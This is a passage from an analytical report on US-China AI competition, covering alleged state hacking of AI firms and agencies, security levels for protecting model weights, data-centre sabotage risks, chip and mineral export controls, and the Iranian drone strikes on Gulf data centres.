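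The Artex case is less clear because separate findings are easily confused. Artex is a tool that automates the stages of a break-in. A Chinese engineer released it for defensive use in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, and hackers then adapted it. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that intruders using Artex had sometimes gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. Researchers had by then found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the alert did not blame China or mention any breach of an American agency.

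Three weeks later, on 4 December, the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China were suspected of using Artex to break into government systems, including an FBI crime database and systems at the Agriculture Department. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) includes the CIA among the targets of the Artex attacks, while Gulf News treats the breach of a CIA system as a separate incident. An American official said the CIA system held no classified information. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation".

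Microsoft has separately reported that a group aligned with China used Artex against hundreds of organisations. This makes the officials' account more plausible, but it does not show that the same group broke into the American agencies. The nationality of the tool's author is also weak evidence, because anyone could download the tool. The officials may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, that they don't want to reveal. Until some of it becomes public, the attribution remains a serious but unproven allegation.

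Neither campaign is known to have taken frontier AI technology, but both matter to the rivalry because they reduce the effort that ordinary spying takes, which makes it harder to deter by denial. A government that finds intruders in dozens of its networks at once may mistake the work of a fast tool for a coordinated campaign.

### American operations against China

The record looks one-sided partly because American companies, prosecutors and newspapers produce most of it. The United States also spies on China, as Trump admits. The best-documented case involves Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden and published by newspapers in 2014 show that the National Security Agency broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and to use the company's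 equipment to spy on other countries that bought it. According to the German press, the agency obtained the source code of some Huawei products.

This is stronger evidence than most accusations, because the agency wrote the documents for its own use. The operation also resembles what American officials now accuse China of doing, in that a state's intelligence service entered a private technology company and took some of its most valuable secrets. One difference is that the United States says it does not pass stolen trade secrets to its own companies. That distinction would matter little to Huawei, and it could become meaningless with frontier AI, where the same model may be both a commercial product and a military asset.

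Chinese authorities have made many accusations of their own. In 2022 they said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In 2025 police in Harbin named three Americans as NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. Later that year the Ministry of State Security alleged a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's official time. The Chinese reports contain some technical detail, but outsiders can't verify most of it, and American agencies generally neither confirm nor deny such charges. The Chinese accusations deserve about the same caution as the American officials' claims about Artex.

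None of these operations targeted a frontier AI laboratory. American spies may have less reason to steal Chinese model weights, since DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have published the weights of many of their models. They would probably be more interested in training methods, chip supplies and military customers. Chinese companies might also be reluctant to announce a successful American intrusion, especially if their government told them to keep quiet.

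### What stays hidden

None of these cases has been shown to involve a government stealing the weights of a leading model, the act that would matter most for deterrence. The best-proved theft of AI technology has no proven link to a state, and the hacking campaigns with the strongest alleged state links have not been shown to have taken frontier AI technology. Nor is any of these cases a publicly confirmed act of state sabotage against a frontier training run. The consultancy Gladstone AI has reported attacks on data centres, but that is a different claim.

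A training run can be a target for sabotage. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It described this as one person's act, not a foreign service's. ByteDance had full access to its own machines and could question the suspect, but a developer facing a skilled intruder might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, fix it and never report an attack.

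A company may keep an intrusion private even after discovering it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion from a newspaper more than a year later. Anthropic, by contrast, publicised the GTG-1002 campaign, in which it could present itself as having caught the hackers.

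Such choices can greatly distort the public record. Suppose there are 100 intrusions and half succeed. Victims discover 30 of the 50 failures but only 10 of the 50 successes, because successful intruders are better at hiding. They publish half of the failures they find (15) and a fifth of the successes (2). The public hears of 17 intrusions and concludes that about 12 percent succeed, when the true figure is 50 percent.

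These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible. Ding's case fits the pattern. He had been uploading files for about a year, and Google learned that he was running a Chinese company only after he presented it at an investor conference in Beijing, which a professional spy would not have needed to do.

Governments also distort the public record by keeping some thefts secret. An indictment can deter other thieves, but it may also reveal how investigators caught the accused, so intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly. An undisclosed theft can still affect the rivalry, because the American and Chinese governments act on what their own intelligence services tell them. A sudden reaction by either government to an apparently minor incident might therefore be a response to a much larger one that neither has disclosed.

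## Assessments of how well AI developers can resist theft and sabotage

Security researchers assess how easily someone could steal from an AI company by examining its defences and judging which attackers would get through them. Known thefts are a poor guide because many intrusions stay secret.

### RAND's five levels

The usual standard for assessing AI developers' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and sets out what a company would need to keep each class out.

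| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
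| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

An attacker has to beat every layer of security. If a top agency had a 50 percent chance of beating each one, and the layers were independent, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time and eight layers about 0.4 percent of the time. But a bribed employee, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine, can bypass several layers at once, so RAND recommends that companies keep fewer copies and give fewer people access.

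A state can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 64 percent.

When RAND (2024) announced the study, it gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 percent chance. These odds assume an ordinary technology company with SL1 security, so they are not estimates of how Anthropic or OpenAI would fare today.

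The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state. The scale is therefore least certain at the levels that matter most to great-power rivalry. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and it offered the levels as guidance rather than as a pass-or-fail test for companies. The levels also cover only the theft or copying of weights, so a company with a high rating might still lose a data centre to sabotage.

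### Where the leading developers stand

No company met RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) in July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below that level. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

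Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, Khaleej Times reports, and that it keeps some of its security controls secret so that attackers can't study them. RAND did not answer Reuters' questions. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't test a control it doesn't know about, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point. In a risk report in August, Gupta writes, the company acknowledged that its protections would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached that standard. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about whether its protections would stop criminals and ordinary insiders, as SL3 protections should.

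An incident from April 2026 suggests why insiders are hard to stop. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models for unassigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip, closed it the same day, and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

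Reaching SL3 is mostly a matter of effort. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months. Going beyond SL3 means cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers much more tightly and letting fewer employees near the models. Rosen expects this to slow development, and UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* quotes her as saying that it would have a real economic cost.

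A company also has too little reason to pay that cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each further layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Suppose that a measure costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it only $200 million a year on average, so the company will decline to pay for it. If the same theft would cost the rest of the country another $20 billion, the measure is worth $2.2 billion a year to the country as a whole, and the government should pay for it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, would rather compel the companies, and told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

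### What the companies promise

Most large developers have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts 11 policies that cover the security of model weights. But a policy can mention weight security without promising much, and Anthropic's policy shows how a firm commitment can become conditional.

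The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used what Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold of ability, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards, including against theft. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4. Anthropic itself promises only to maintain its existing protections, keep central logs of its important development work to help detect intruders and disloyal insiders, and complete ambitious research projects on defence against the best-resourced attackers.

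Anthropic says that if it alone paused to improve its safeguards, less careful developers would set the pace. The race models describe the same prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's remedy also resembles theirs, because some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Its policy adds that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to guard their model weights against each other. On that view, how much security a model needs depends partly on whether the United States and China can reach an agreement.

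The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force whose members include security engineers from frontier AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to start years earlier, because nobody can quickly add the necessary features to finished buildings and chips. The standard is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if both timelines hold, the defences might not be ready until after the model they are meant to protect has been built.

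### Gladstone's study of data centres

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, published a study that covered sabotage as well as theft. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who wrote it, spent a year talking to national security officials, data-centre operators and AI researchers. They and a group of former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage also visited a leading American technology company's data centre. According to TIME, which saw a redacted version of the study before publication, the brothers concluded that all the top AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and to cheap sabotage.

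Their most quoted claim is that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Repairs would take that long partly because Chinese factories make most or all of the supply of many critical components, and some buyers already wait years for them. The brothers expect China to delay deliveries further if it thinks the United States is about to develop superintelligence. They would take unexplained delays as a sign that China was keeping the parts for itself, but such delays would be hard to interpret during a worldwide building boom, when deliveries are late anyway.

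Attackers reportedly stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre. Another reported attack, on a single component of a similar centre, would have shut the centre for months if it had worked.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The public version sensibly omits the method of the $20,000 attack, so independent engineers can't test the price or the length of the outage. TIME does not identify the companies or the attackers, or give dates for the attacks, and "intellectual property" need not mean model weights. One site visit can't establish that every data centre is vulnerable, although the interviews may have covered others. Gladstone also sells advice on this subject to the government. OpenAI said that a former employee's claims in the study about weaknesses at the company "appear outdated", and the brothers found that security at the laboratories had improved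 somewhat.

The exact price hardly matters, because any major state could easily afford the attack even if it cost $2 million, a hundred times as much. The claim about the outage matters far more, since losing a data centre for a year could decide a close race, while losing it for a week would be an expensive nuisance. A developer could shorten an outage by storing spare parts, so the weakness may be easier to correct than the alarming ratio suggests. Edouard Harris is less hopeful about security as a whole and fears that dozens of new sites will prove impossible to upgrade.

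### Military-grade protection or deliberate exposure

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the most dangerous AI projects resemble private nuclear facilities and need similar protection. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For high-risk ones, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He considers Anthropic's proposal for compulsory transparency useful but inadequate, because disclosure doesn't prevent espionage.

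He relies heavily on Gladstone, so his essay does not independently confirm Gladstone's findings, and he writes of "attacks" where TIME describes a single $20,000 attack. He argues more convincingly that secure buildings and supply chains take years to create while models improve within months, so a government that waits for proof of a disastrous theft will act too late.

Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would rather leave AI projects open to sabotage, so that neither side has to fear a sudden victory by the other. This vulnerability also gives a frightened government a chance to look inside a rival's project and find that the danger is smaller than it thought.

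Arnold's own work strengthens their case. He argued in AI Frontiers that governments can't see enough of their rivals' progress, and classifying models and research methods would leave them seeing even less. He could reply that an American government has no duty to reassure Chinese spies, and that a stolen model is a certain loss, while letting a rival see more might not calm it. That reply is convincing if the thief would quickly overtake its victim, but less so if theft would only keep a worried follower close behind.

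SL3 is close to what MAIM requires, which is security that stops criminals but not foreign states. American companies fall slightly short of SL3, so they may have arrived at something like mutual vulnerability without anyone choosing it. But this vulnerability is badly suited to deterrence, because it exposes the weights to theft as well as the machines to sabotage. A rival can steal the model and keep racing, whereas MAIM is meant to make both sides stop.

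### Whether weights and data centres can be protected separately

A government might therefore want to lock up the weights but leave the project open to disruption. Some measures would allow this and others would not, although the effects in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements:

| Measure | Theft of weights | Sabotage | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight store | Much harder | Little change | Little change |
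| Network with no outside connection | Harder | Hacking harder, bombing unchanged | Much less |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Harder | Harder from inside | Less, with fewer informants |
| Training spread over several sites | Easier, with more places to guard | A single strike does less | More sites to watch |
| Stock of spare parts | No change | Shorter outages | No change |

The first measure works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the weights fill two terabytes and only 10 kilobytes a second can leave the store, copying them out would take more than six years. The same connection could carry more than a thousand words a second, enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. Thiergart and colleagues include one in case everything else fails.

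Such a limit wouldn't protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research ideas are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A follower that could no longer steal models might still learn enough to keep up, so it would have less to fear from tight security around the weights.

Protecting weights can make a physical attack more effective. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each store of weights, and the machines that work directly on them, inside one building, and they accept that this might rule out training a model across several sites. Defence against missiles, by contrast, calls for dispersal. The proposed construction rules also depend on whether a site's owner fears mainly the theft of weights or sabotage as well, so a developer could put a very secure store inside a data centre whose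 power and cooling remained exposed.

That may be the best available compromise between Arnold's position and the MAIM paper's, but an isolated network and vetted staff would still remove the mildest forms of sabotage. A rival would then have few options short of missiles, unless Gladstone is right about cheap attacks on components.

The change to SL5 would also be dangerous in itself. A company would make it when it was close to automating AI research, and a rival that noticed the preparations could infer how close the company was. A rival that already had spies or hidden software inside the company would have perhaps six months to use them before losing them.

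## State pressure on AI companies and contests in third countries

A government can set back a rival's AI companies by blocking them from buying what they need, without having to break into them. The United States mainly restricts chips, while China mainly restricts the minerals used in chips and weapons. Neither treats such restrictions as acts of war. But both governments depend on companies to carry out the restrictions, and companies that stand to lose money look for ways around them, often through a third country.

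### American limits on chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said they were meant to keep China from buying or making advanced chips critical for "military advantage".

American policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind the company's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against granting licences but attached conditions. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China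 could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

The United States approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. American policy still allows some H200 sales, but on 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips, without saying why or for how long.

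One likely reason is that Beijing did not want the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, even though the companies are short of computing power. This policy makes sense if Chinese leaders expect Washington to ban the H200 again, because a ban would do more harm to companies that had built their work around it.

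### China's limits on minerals

On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls again. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China added controls on seven of the 17 rare earths, metallic elements used in phones, electric cars and weapons. It broadened the controls that October. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's share of the world's rare-earth refining capacity at about 70 percent.

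These measures soon led to a deal. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in late 2025, China suspended many of the new restrictions for a year, and the United States held back some tariffs, including an additional 100 percent tariff. Trump approved the H200 sales a few weeks later. China's control over mineral supplies may have helped persuade him, but Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales for months.

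China has kept the threat available. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by only two months, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing rules remain in force. A ban on exports to American military users is also still in place. That month China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "countermeasures" against a new American chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But five days after the rule took effect, the ministry extended the pause on the gallium and germanium ban. At least at first, Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping the trade truce than about retaliating against the rule.

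### Pressure on particular companies and people

The United States can blacklist individual companies by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers then need a licence to sell them controlled goods, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added 140 entities in December 2024, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports, and the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. Zhipu still went public in Hong Kong a year later and remains among China's leading AI start-ups. A blacklist can make chips more expensive and harder to get, but it cannot take away a company's engineers or domestic customers.

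Governments also block takeovers. In September 2017 Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company. China can also block deals between two foreign companies if they need its approval to keep doing business there. In August 2023 Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because China had not approved it, and had to pay Tower $353 million. A regulator can therefore impose a large cost on a foreign company simply by not answering. Both cases concern chips, and neither proves that the government's motive was AI.

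In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain one as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. Such limits may prevent some leaks, but they also end many of the casual conversations through which researchers in one country learn what worries their counterparts in the other.

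The US government has also pressured American AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued. Chinese analysts could take the dispute as evidence either that American AI companies are independent of the state or that the state is bringing them under control.

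### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers bring China some of the chips it cannot legally buy. In one case described by 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, a network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. That is a fifteenth of what Nvidia legally sold to China in one quarter of 2026, though investigators presumably miss other networks.

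Pressure on the countries through which chips reach China can work. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for re-export, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The fall may overstate the success, because Chinese companies could more easily leave the chips in Malaysia and rent them.

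An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a trained model.

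The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this kind of arrangement. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's peak computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H200s. If the engineers' servers held the usual eight chips each, the engineers had rented about 2,400 chips, or three times the limit.

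Staying under the limit would still allow serious work. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its main model of December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. A cluster of 750 comparable chips would need

2,800,000 / (750 × 24) ≈ 156 days.

A company could also rent 750 chips at each of several sites. Because the rule counts linked data centres together, the company would have to keep the sites unlinked. It could still use them to answer users' questions, but training one large model would be harder.

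The rule also puts pressure on the host countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The Commerce Department says it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

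BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered rented computing. It had earlier advised that a company providing computing power was outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Mueller's warning that a precise red line shows an opponent how far it can safely go fits Chinese behaviour well. Chinese companies rented chips abroad and bought more than a million Nvidia gaming cards that fell just below the export limits. But when a government changes a rule and says the new meaning always applied, companies that tried to comply have less reason to do so again.

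### Free Chinese models

Chinese developers also compete for third countries by giving their models away. Most publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download and adapt. According to 80,000 Hours, this has made the models popular around the world, including in the United States, but China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

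Beijing cannot take back the weights of a model that a foreign company has downloaded, so the company does not depend on China as it would on a chip supplier. Washington still loses some influence, because it can no longer deny the company a capable model by telling American developers to withhold theirs. The company will still need chips to run the model, and the best are American designs. A third country may therefore prefer to take Chinese models and American chips.

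### The Gulf bargain and the strikes of March 2026

The United Arab Emirates had to choose between Chinese and American technology. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. According to the Tehran Times article *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), in the larger bargain that followed, Abu Dhabi traded its technological ties with China for advanced Nvidia chips and deals with American companies. The newspaper is Iranian and hostile to the arrangement. G42 is leading work on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion.

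Drones struck data centres in the region before the campus was running. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

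AWS did not name the attacker, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The armed forces do use AWS, for example to run an unclassified version of Claude, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that they did not disclose whether the attacks affected them. Iran's claim in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles is much less certain. Amazon's own account mentions damage in March and April.

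In September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its three UAE zones, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. The companies' first statements had made the attacks look minor, and recovery had seemed to be under way within days. Cloud providers keep spare capacity nearby because they expect to lose a building occasionally, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several of the clusters that were meant to back one another up.

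This is the best available check on Gladstone's claim that a cheap attack could disable a data centre for six months to a year. The method differed from the one Gladstone described, and a continuing war may have delayed repairs. Still, the sites had not fully recovered after more than six months, and AWS does not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027. The fences and guards that protect such sites from intruders gave no protection against aircraft.

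The strikes also show that a state at war may treat a commercial data centre as a military target if the enemy's forces use it. Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in April. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that by September the UAE was reconsidering the design. The UAE will probably spread the campus across the country, and it may put the most sensitive parts inside mountains and add missile interceptors. G42 says work is proceeding as planned. Mazarr recommends this kind of dispersal, but it took an actual attack to make the UAE consider it.

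The Iranian strikes are weak evidence about sabotage between great powers. Iran was already under attack by the United States, so it had no threshold of war left to cross. It struck openly and sought credit, whereas a peacetime saboteur would probably want to hide. The data centres it hit were in small neighbouring countries and supported banks, delivery services and business software. Nobody has reported that they were being used to train a frontier model. China would face quite different risks if it bombed an AI laboratory's data centre in Virginia.

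An American data centre in the Gulf may tempt a rival more than one in Virginia, because an attack there could delay an American company without killing anyone on American soil. Foreign sites add a step to the escalation ladder, between hacking and missile strikes on a great power's own territory. As more frontier computing moves abroad, the United States will increasingly have to decide whether it would treat such an attack as one on itself.

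### Whether a cut-off leads to theft or sabotage

Critics of chip controls often argue that a country that cannot buy chips will steal or sabotage AI systems it cannot match. The argument is stronger for theft than for sabotage, because a country that steals a model's weights does not need chips to train the model, though it still needs them to run it.

Suppose that training a leading model uses 40 units of computing power and the rest serves users. Suppose also that the value of serving users is the square root of the capacity devoted to it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, and four times the capacity is worth only twice as much.

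| Computing power available | Left for users after training | Left for users after theft | Value of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 30 | None, since it cannot train the model | 30 | 5.5 |
| 10 | None, since it cannot train the model | 10 | 3.2 |

In this invented case, the follower finds theft considerably more attractive after losing half its chips. Theft becomes less valuable than it was at the start only when the follower has lost about 95 percent of its computing power. Real controls have been far less strict than that.

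The public cases only partly fit the argument. Linwei Ding began copying Google's designs in about May 2022, five months before the first chip controls, and Chinese hackers were stealing American technology long before that, so the controls can't have started the practice, though they may have redirected it. US officials reportedly suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited a woman close to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, partly to encourage sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Beijing denies trying to spy on him. One estimate that 80,000 Hours cites suggests that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, so copying is clearly useful to companies that are short of chips, but it would also be useful to companies with plenty.

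The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because a government desperate enough to risk a crisis over AI computing would hardly turn away chips it could import legally. Beijing seems to think it can wait, at least for now.

Sabotage depends more on what the rival still has to lose. Let g be its gain from wrecking a project, d the chance that the victim identifies it, and T the value of the trade that the victim would then cut off. Leaving other forms of retaliation aside, sabotage pays when

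g > d × T.

If g is 10, d is one half and T is 30, the expected penalty is 15 and the rival holds back. If the victim has already cut off two-thirds of that trade for other reasons, the expected penalty falls to 5 and sabotage becomes worthwhile. Economic pressure can therefore replace riskier acts as long as a government keeps some of it in reserve and can credibly offer to lift what it has imposed, as with China's suspended mineral controls. A government that has imposed a total and permanent embargo has no trade left to threaten.

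No public case links the chip controls to an attack on an American AI project, perhaps partly because Chinese companies had cheaper and safer options than sabotage. They could smuggle chips, buy weaker ones or rent the best ones abroad. Renting was the largest route, and a new rule now closes much of it, so the coming years will be a better test of whether the controls provoke attacks. Evidence that they do would be a rise in theft from AI companies without a similar rise in industries that face no export controls, but there are still too few known cases to make that comparison.

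### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most dangerous case. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, produces the H200 and most other leading AI chips. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020, but in October 2024 researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found TSMC-made silicon inside. Another customer had apparently ordered it. American rules now presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers fall under the export controls, and the November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

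A war over Taiwan would probably stop its chip factories, whoever won, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers. If the United States and China each got 50 units of chips from Taiwan, both would lose 50. If export controls had already reduced China's supply to 10, China would lose 10 and the United States 50. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative position in AI could then see the loss of the factories as an advantage.

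The export controls remove one of China's reasons not to invade Taiwan, but it has much stronger ones, including the danger of nuclear war and the damage to the rest of its trade. It also still relies on Taiwanese factories for ordinary chips and, through rented data centres, for many of the best ones. Selling H200s to China would partly restore the reason that the controls removed, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Beijing's refusal to import them in quantity has the opposite effect.

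American efforts to depend less on Taiwan could also be destabilising. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, and each new factory there reduces what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan. This makes American AI development less vulnerable to a blockade, but it also weakens one American motive for defending the island. Hiim and Tunsjø already think that Chinese leaders might persuade themselves that the United States would stay out.

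## Measured inequalities in economic and military capacity

The United States is far ahead of China in AI chips, but its best models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Russia trails both countries badly in AI but has more nuclear warheads than either. Whether a government prefers to steal from a rival, sabotage it or leave it alone depends partly on how wide these gaps are and whether it expects them to last.

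### Computing power

Published estimates of the American advantage over China in AI computing power range from five to 16 times. 80,000 Hours gives the highest figure but does not explain its method. A better-documented estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. It uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts it at five.

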